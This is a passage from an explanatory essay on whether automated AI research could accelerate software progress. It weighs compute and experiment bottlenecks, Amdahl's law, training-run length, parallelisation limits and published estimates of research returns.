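The other figures are weak too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Wages, computing prices and training runs all followed strong trends, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Whitfill and Wu obtained similar results when they used only DeepMind's data, left out 2024 or allowed for differences in local wages. But calculating computing prices another way lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below one.

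Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like developers to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much each team achieves. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents instead of people. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they could work with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

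### Whether small experiments are enough

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that copies could do a great deal with a fixed stock of chips. They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, design each test more carefully, and stop unpromising runs early. They could also make training more efficient. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

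These savings could make a large difference. If the copies learned ten times as much from each unit of experiment compute, that would have the same effect as ten times as many chips for experiments. With equal weights and σ = 0.83, effort in the running example would rise about 90-fold instead of 14-fold. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on effort would rise from 2-fold to 20-fold.

A sceptic can reply that more efficient training does not allow more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier moves too. If an algorithm makes every training run twice as effective, the developer's largest model also becomes more capable, and a test at one hundredth of that model's scale still takes one hundredth as many chips.

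Davidson objects to this reply. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that even "small" experiments have grown. A leading developer's small test may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many improvements without a full-size run, but far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Josephson accepts that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, but suggests that the smallest useful experiment gets larger over time.

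*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence for both sides. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and estimated the computing power behind each. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computing power in total, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Testing them could still require many chips at once, however.

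Among the other innovations, however, the number of computing operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep growing at their past rate, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett's figures are probably too low, because researchers seldom report failed experiments in their papers and often leave full-scale tests to others.

With 600,000 chips for experiments, the developer in the running example could run 75,000 experiments at once if each needed eight chips, or one for every 270 copies. If each needed 1,000 chips, it could run only 600, or one for every 33,000 copies. The copies could spend a very long time choosing and designing each experiment, but a developer that already had 33,000 copies per experiment would probably gain little from more copies.

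An improvement discovered on small models may also help them much less than it helps large ones. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the changes behind that figure on small models and could explain a gain of less than tenfold. They estimate that other changes they did not test added a further gain of less than tenfold at that scale.

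Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as models grow: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The exact share is uncertain because they extrapolated their figures for large models from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Josephson reaches a similar conclusion from separate tests, in which three changes that help at any scale together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train. By comparison, earlier work attributes a 10- to 50-fold gain to the Transformer at large scale.

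This weakens Davidson's argument from past progress. Algorithms may have seemed to keep improving partly because developers kept using more computing power, which made the Transformer's advantage larger every year. A developer with fixed hardware would miss that part of the gain.

But a change that helps most at large scale may still be easy to find at small scale. The Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the weakest level of performance that Gundlach and colleagues compared, and they needed only small models to see that the gap widened with size. Ideas that look useless in small models are harder to find. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small for memory to matter much. Even so, a good researcher could have worked out the memory savings on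 paper, and copies could do an enormous amount of such reasoning. Anthropic's AI researchers have had mixed results applying findings from small models to full-size ones.

Sceptics also cite estimates of σ from other industries. Davidson reports a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing and a range across the economy that implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. He gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but copies would change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, while an AI developer could have smarter and faster ones too. The median guess of eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as its best. Over time, firms also find better ways to use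 abundant labour, and fast-thinking copies might reorganise research within weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't show what σ is in AI research. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which leads him to a σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this range on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He says that the choice of σ within the range makes little difference in the early stages, but a 5,000-fold increase in labour raises effort 14-fold at the low end and 71-fold at the high end. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient within a year, a forecast that also depends on whether progress compounds.

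If λ is within Davidson's range of 0.4 to 0.8, 20 million copies would make progress about 3 to 30 times as fast with equal weights, or about 2 to 10 times as fast with a weight of two thirds on compute. Neither range includes any savings on experiments beyond those that σ already reflects. Before allowing for experiment compute, the same values of λ gave speed-ups of 30 to 900 times.

### Why mathematics moves faster than medicine

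If scarce experiments limit what extra researchers can do, AI should speed up a field more when the field needs few experiments. Recent results in mathematics fit this expectation. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, according to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to its determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in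 my kitchen* (2026). Checking a finished Lean proof requires no laboratory and very little computing power.

In medicine, researchers can't avoid slow experiments this way. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. More copies might have found the drug sooner or designed a better trial, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and see what happened.

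In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who introduced the basic equation) explains such differences with a model that divides research into tasks. Progress depends on all the tasks, and a parameter θ determines how much the slowest ones hold back the rest. At θ = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, the pace follows the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, an average that low values dominate. If a laboratory becomes infinitely productive at one of two equally important tasks, the pace only doubles.

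Jones also lets the laboratory shift money to whichever tasks are holding it back. If AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks and the rest take up a share s of the current budget, his formula with θ = −1 implies that progress can become at most 1/s² times as fast. That limit is 400-fold if the remaining tasks take up 5% of the budget, but only 2.25-fold if they take up two thirds.

Jones expects enormous gains from highly capable AI in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, and much smaller gains in drug development or particle physics. He notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important step in biology radically faster without speeding up drug design much overall. To estimate how strong bottlenecks are, he uses his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found a θ of about −1 in the median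 field. But that study compared teams made up of different people, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when machines take over whole tasks.

AI research is hard to place on this scale. Jones groups software design with pure mathematics, which makes sense for programs that can be tested quickly. Training a language model is also software work, but testing changes to it takes much of the research budget. If computing power accounts for two thirds of spending, the 2.25-fold limit would apply to AI research at θ = −1. This assumes that the developer can use its savings on labour to buy more chips. If its hardware is fixed, the limit falls to 1.5-fold.

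Those limits don't account for differences in how much computing power each kind of AI research needs. Copies could quickly test a faster way of running an existing model, while a new model design might need large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, and they warn that this could speed up growth only briefly. By Amdahl's law, the work that copies had not sped up would then limit further progress. The work that is easier to check may also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, even 20 million copies cannot make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

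## Steps that must happen in order

A research team often has to see the result of one experiment before it can choose the next. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, however many workers there are. Even a developer with unlimited chips would face this limit, because starting a second training run doesn't make the first one finish sooner.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967, while discussing how fast large computers could become. Think Insights' *Amdahl's Law* gives his formula in words. In symbols, it is:

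speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Suppose nothing can shorten a share s of a project's original time, and the rest becomes p times faster. However large p gets, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/s. For example, if a tenth of a project always takes the same time, no workforce can make the whole project more than ten times faster.

Even a small share of work that must be done in order limits the speedup from adding machines. In *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture*, Kale (2019) gives the example of a program that can divide 99% of its work among 100 machines but runs only 50 times as fast as on one.

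Suppose copies could perfectly divide all the work except the steps that must happen in order. If those steps took up a tenth of the project's time with the original 4,000 researchers, 200,000 copies would finish 8.5 times as fast and 20 million copies just under ten times as fast, so the extra 19.8 million would add very little. If the steps took up 1% of the time, the speed-ups would be 34-fold and 98-fold.

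Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. A developer with 20 million copies could also take on thousands of new projects, and might make many more discoveries each year even if no single project went much faster. The law is therefore a better guide to how quickly a developer can complete a chain of discoveries that build on one another than to how many discoveries it can make in total.

### Training runs

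Training a leading model is often the longest single wait in AI development. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that training takes about three months, while a developer's leading models come out one to two years apart. If copies made every other step instantaneous but training still took three months, new models could appear only four to eight times as often.

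But developers can choose shorter runs. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, and may have a better model by the same date.

A simple calculation gives the same limit. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to T · e^(−gT). This is largest when T = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when progress is faster. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so g is about 1.4 a year and the best length is about 8.6 months. If copies made algorithms improve ten times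 as fast on fixed hardware, the best length would fall to about 33 days.

Davidson concludes that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. When an algorithm halves the computing power needed for a model of a given ability, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time. By Davidson's rough median estimate, software would have to double in efficiency about five times for the pace of software progress to double. Training time would also have to halve, which requires a sixth doubling. The delay matters more in extreme scenarios, where retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

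Retraining time also matters more if full automation comes suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled a developer whose software doubles in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. In one version, the developer reaches runaway progress after five months if every improvement takes effect at once. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

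These figures may overstate the delay because they leave out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model. They could also understate it, because Davidson assumes that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips. Trammell points out that many of the computations in a run can't start until earlier ones finish. Developers can use more chips to do more runs at once, but they may need faster chips or better methods to shorten each run.

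### Chains of experiments

Shorter experiments can also form long chains. Suppose a new training method involves ten design choices with four options each, and the best option for each choice depends on the earlier ones. A developer that settles the choices one at a time needs ten rounds of four experiments, or 40 in all. To settle everything in one round, it would have to test all 4^10 (about a million) combinations.

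If this developer could run 20,000 experiments at once, 5,000 times as many as before, it could test all combinations of seven choices in each round and finish a long chain about seven times as fast. Copies alone would not achieve even that, because they don't bring more chips for experiments. But if the ten choices did not affect one another, the developer could run all 40 experiments at once and finish in a single round.

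How much a larger workforce speeds up research therefore depends on how often one discovery changes the value of another. Good judgement also helps, because a copy that can usually predict an experiment's result can start the next one early and redo the work only when it guessed wrong.

Trying several approaches in parallel makes sense when nobody knows which will succeed. If each has an independent 10% chance, ten approaches give a 65% chance that at least one works, and 44 give a 99% chance. Further attempts at the same step add almost nothing. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger or each approach is less likely to work, and that combining parallel and sequential attempts brought the highest profits.

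*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That would be an elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens of about 0.1. The measure is crude, because many of the extra tokens may have gone into other work or into better experiments. Scarce chips could explain the result as easily as serial steps could.

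### Trammell's ceiling

In the basic equation, a developer can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers, even if λ is low. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a project to make a robot factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. The factory won't be twice as productive within ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the project, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

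Better tools could change this. The engineers could test many changes at once with an accurate simulator of the production line, and they could rebuild the factory faster with better robots. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. His example from AI is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, which lets one project make productive use of more computing power at the same time.

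In Trammell's model, useful research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. In the basic equation, this means replacing the number of researchers, L, with the smaller of L and P, where P is the largest number that current tools can put to use. If P were 100,000, then 20 million copies would achieve no more than 100,000 would. At λ = 0.6, the middle of the range that seems defensible for copies, progress would be about seven times as fast as with the original 4,000 researchers, compared with about 170 times as fast without the limit.

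The ceiling can rise as technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. It rises at least as fast as research inputs. The usual models then still hold, and progress accelerates as they predict.
2. It rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
3. It rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

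The basic equation shows how narrow the differences between these cases can be. On fixed hardware, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of copies but also makes further improvements harder to find. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of useful researchers has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), which is about 1.4 if λ is twice β. With that ratio, progress would follow the first case if each doubling of efficiency at least doubled the ceiling, the second if it raised the ceiling by a factor between 1.4 and 2, and the third if it raised the ceiling by just 1.4. With a smaller rise, growth would slow.

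Past growth may be weak evidence of which case applies. Trammell thinks tools for working in parallel have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, the ceiling would hardly show up in historical data, and economists could miss it until the number of researchers suddenly multiplied. Copies could work on raising the ceiling, but the ceiling would limit that research too.

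MacAskill suggests a more gradual version, in which a growing population of AI researchers takes on the easily divided tasks first. Each further task is harder to divide, so λ falls as the population grows, but the gains never stop completely. This seems more realistic than a sharp cut-off, since some parts of AI research surely divide better than others. For a 5,000-fold increase, though, it may matter little in practice whether the last few million copies add nothing or very little.

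Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell's proposed test, which could give the task from the nanoGPT speedrun contest to growing groups of agents, could help estimate it. Researchers could find the number at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that number rises. The paper behind Trammell's article also suggests studying the contest's past records. If the improvements behind those records work independently, separate teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works well only with the earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

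In the closest experiments so far, eight agents did hardly better than four on machine-learning competitions, but 1,024 agents still did somewhat better than 128 at rebuilding a document converter. Naam argues that large groups of agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. But according to an introduction to Naam's article, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Work on a mathematical proof may be unusually easy to divide, because agents can try many routes without waiting for physical experiments or training runs.

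### Fewer, faster copies

Running copies faster can shorten serial thinking, which adding copies cannot do. Suppose each round of a research project takes nine days of thinking that can't be split among copies, followed by a one-day experiment. Copies at human speed would complete about 36 rounds a year, whether there were a thousand or 20 million. Copies at 100 times human speed would do the thinking in about two hours and complete about 335 rounds a year.

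After that, more speed would hardly help. At 1,000 times human speed, the copies would complete 362 rounds, and they could not complete more than 365 at any speed. They would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments, although they could analyse old results or work on other projects while they waited.

Faster copies also have an advantage over more numerous ones when copies can divide the thinking. If λ = 0.6, 50 times as many researchers working at 100 times human speed would be about 1,000 times as productive at thinking as the original staff, while 5,000 times as many at human speed would be about 170 times as productive. The table adds steps that neither speed nor numbers can shorten. It assumes that the developer can speed up copies without reducing total output, which is generous, but the fast copies would still be ahead in every row even if speeding them up halved total output.

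| Share of the original time that nothing can shorten | 20 million copies at human speed | 200,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 63-fold | 91-fold |
| 10% | 9.5-fold | 9.9-fold |

Whether a developer runs faster copies or more of them matters a great deal when thinking takes nearly all the research time, but very little when experiments take even a tenth of it. A developer would probably do both, using fast copies for the steps that delay everything else and slower ones to explore alternatives.

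Cotra estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect. Yet the company's overall progress has only about doubled, because it also depends on computing power and because ideas get harder to find. Cotra inferred the tenfold figure from that doubling, so the only separate support for it is the staff's informal estimate of about 12-fold.

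### The slow-corporations thought experiment

We can also judge the value of faster researchers by imagining a loss of speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading developer and has 4,000 researchers, like the developer in the running example. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in a calendar year.

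| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

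The companies have different numbers of chips only so that each has the same total computing power over its allotted time. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have finishing a training run within a week, and any benefit AutomatedCorp would get from runs lasting several of its 50 years.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they infer that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at the level today's researchers happen to be at.

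Even a 20-fold gain would be far from proportional. AutomatedCorp has as much labour as 10 million researchers at human speed, 2,500 times what NormalCorp has. A 20-fold speed-up from that increase corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.38, and a tenfold speed-up to about 0.29. The thought experiment therefore supports the weak version of the claim, with a gain as large as Aschenbrenner assumes, but counts against the strong version.

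Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why gains in labour might matter less than losses. Larger teams lose more to duplication and coordination, so they gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp but cut SlowCorp's number only by a factor of five. The two steps are about equal if λ is 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. People also lose time getting started and switching tasks, which makes a week especially short. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, and add that 50 continuous years might also produce more progress than 50 separate years. The best researchers may also matter most, and SlowCorp loses them while AutomatedCorp only gains more of them. Making AutomatedCorp's best researchers better than any human could correct for this, but Greenblatt and Lifland avoided it to keep the example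 simple.

A more serious objection is that companies already balance their spending on researchers and chips. Similarly, cutting a farm's water by a factor of 100 would greatly reduce its wheat crop, but increasing it by the same factor might add hardly any wheat. Amdahl's law implies the same asymmetry for research. If NormalCorp spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, making its researchers 50 times slower would make each project take about 25 times as long, while making them 50 times faster would only halve the time. SlowCorp could therefore be far slower than NormalCorp even if AutomatedCorp were only a little faster.

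Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that progress is so sensitive to the balance between labour and chips. AI researchers in 2025 had more than ten million times as much computing power as when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared 12 years earlier, so the field has made progress with very different mixtures of the two. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader replies that the field had years to adapt, whereas each SlowCorp researcher would suddenly have 625,000 chips and no established way to use them. If AI researchers had always been that slow, they would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would then do better than the thought experiment suggests, so we could infer only a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

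Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. The aliens could doubt that working at human speed would help them much, for the same reasons that people doubt the value of AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland think the step from alien speed to human speed and the step from human speed to AutomatedCorp should bring similar gains, unless there is specific evidence that the returns to labour fall sharply at the current human level.

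But people and the aliens could find such evidence by comparing how long their computers seem to take. To the aliens, a three-month training run would seem to take less than two days, so they would have good reason to think faster researchers would help. To AutomatedCorp's researchers, the same run would seem to take more than 12 years.

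## Whether faster research keeps accelerating

If 20 million copies replaced 4,000 researchers, progress would immediately speed up. Premise 4 is that it would then keep speeding up, because better software would give the developer more copies or better ones. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Even a one-time jump could bring a great deal of progress before it faded. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. Suppose copies at first made this happen eight times as fast, or about every 17 days. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency would slow progress by about 16%. The pace would take about 22 months to fall back to its old level. By then software would be more than 3,000 times as efficient, compared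 with about 30 times at the old pace. The weak version of the claim can therefore hold even if the acceleration does not sustain itself.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on this comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with progress in several fields, including computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Sustaining that pace in the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

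An 18-fold rise in research effort is just over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. That ratio corresponds to r, so r was far above one even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar figures of about 5 to 7 for computing hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though they think these may be somewhat too high. Chip progress did not keep accelerating, because better chips did not create more chip researchers, but better AI software would let a developer run more copies of an AI researcher.

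Headcounts may also overstate how quickly ideas have become harder to find. If the average ability of chip researchers nearly halved, as Ekerdt and Wu estimated for American researchers as a whole, the 18-fold rise in headcount raised total ability only about ninefold, and r was about six. Even a smaller correction for falling ability would make acceleration more likely for copies.

### The condition for acceleration

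The rule that progress speeds up when r is above one follows from the basic equation. When copies do all the research, L = C · A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With hardware fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate. Extra chips would raise C and immediately make progress faster, but would not change whether it then sped up or slowed down.

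Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write the six papers. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

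If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1 month and so on. Infinitely many such doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but software could improve enormously first. Doublings get faster as long as each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slow down if each takes more than twice as many.

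### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate r for a field by comparing how many times its technology doubled with how many times its research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates made by Epoch AI, and Ho and Whitfill added more in 2025.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
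| Computer vision | 1.3 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI |

Most of these estimates are above one, but the margins of error are wide. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above one. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed.

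Applying these figures to copies takes much guesswork. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements after a model's main training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stay fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers on fixed hardware could not find algorithms that work only at larger scales. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

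The upward adjustments nearly triple the original figure, but the downward ones more than cancel them. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Eth and Davidson reached a similar range of about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. An r slightly above one is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a value well below one.

### A λ that is too high

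Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster and takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

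This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in speed when copies replace people. If research became eight times faster at that point, every doubling would take an eighth as long, and progress would become another ten times faster in about two months.

The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, however. If each extra researcher duplicates some of the others' work, λ must be below one. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and 5,000 times as many would make it about 150,000 times as fast. A few people or AI agents can sometimes achieve more together than they would separately, but it is hard to believe this would continue through 12 doublings of the workforce.

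More likely, the estimate of λ is unreliable, because steady growth in a field determines only the ratio r = λ/β. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit the same history as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01. The averages are therefore much better evidence for an r of about 1.4 than for either exponent's value.

The separate values of λ and β still matter for takeoff, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. The table repeats the calculation by Chan and colleagues with the same r but lower values of λ, including the range of 0.4 to 0.8 that seems defensible for copies.

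| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.8 | 28 months | 30,000-fold |
| 0.6 | 37 months | 1 million-fold |
| 0.4 | 55 months | 1 billion-fold |

With heavy duplication, progress could take more than four years to become ten times as fast, not counting the initial jump. It might never get there, because software would first have to become a billion times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits.

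### Progress that came from more chips

Estimates of r also come from years in which developers' computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. Suppose a field's researchers double in number while its experiment compute rises eightfold, and its software efficiency doubles twice. An economist who counts only researchers will estimate r at 2. But if researchers and chips contribute equally, research effort has also doubled twice, so efficiency has doubled only once for each doubling of effort. With the number of chips fixed, doubling the researchers would produce only half a doubling of effort, and r would be 0.5. The economist could therefore predict an explosion when progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

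Algorithms that work best at large scale add to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities would eventually stagnate if computing power stopped growing, even if algorithms kept improving. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With fixed hardware, developers would have good reason to seek algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

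Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which may undervalue improvements in the copies' ability.

### How close current AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress would already keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore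 at least double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

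Cotra's more recent estimate of a tenfold gain at Anthropic is close to that, but it reflects newer, more capable models. Total research effort also rises less than tenfold if experiments slow researchers down. Still, the gain per point appears to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

The threshold is uncertain. If efficiency doubled 1.9 times for each doubling of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be only about 8% per point, and current AI would already meet it. That estimate counts only researchers, so it probably attributes to them some gains that came from growing computing power.

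Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that the returns to running more AI researchers fall quickly. In METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun contest, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Contributors estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but spending on people kept bringing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, and better agents would presumably get further.

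Progress could also accelerate briefly and then stall if AI sped up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and optimising code, but more slowly at work that most of the economy needs.

### Efficiency and capability

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and its efficiency on those tasks to rise fast enough.

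Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the slower of two improvements, in AI's efficiency and in its capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the developer has to spread the same computing power across all of them.

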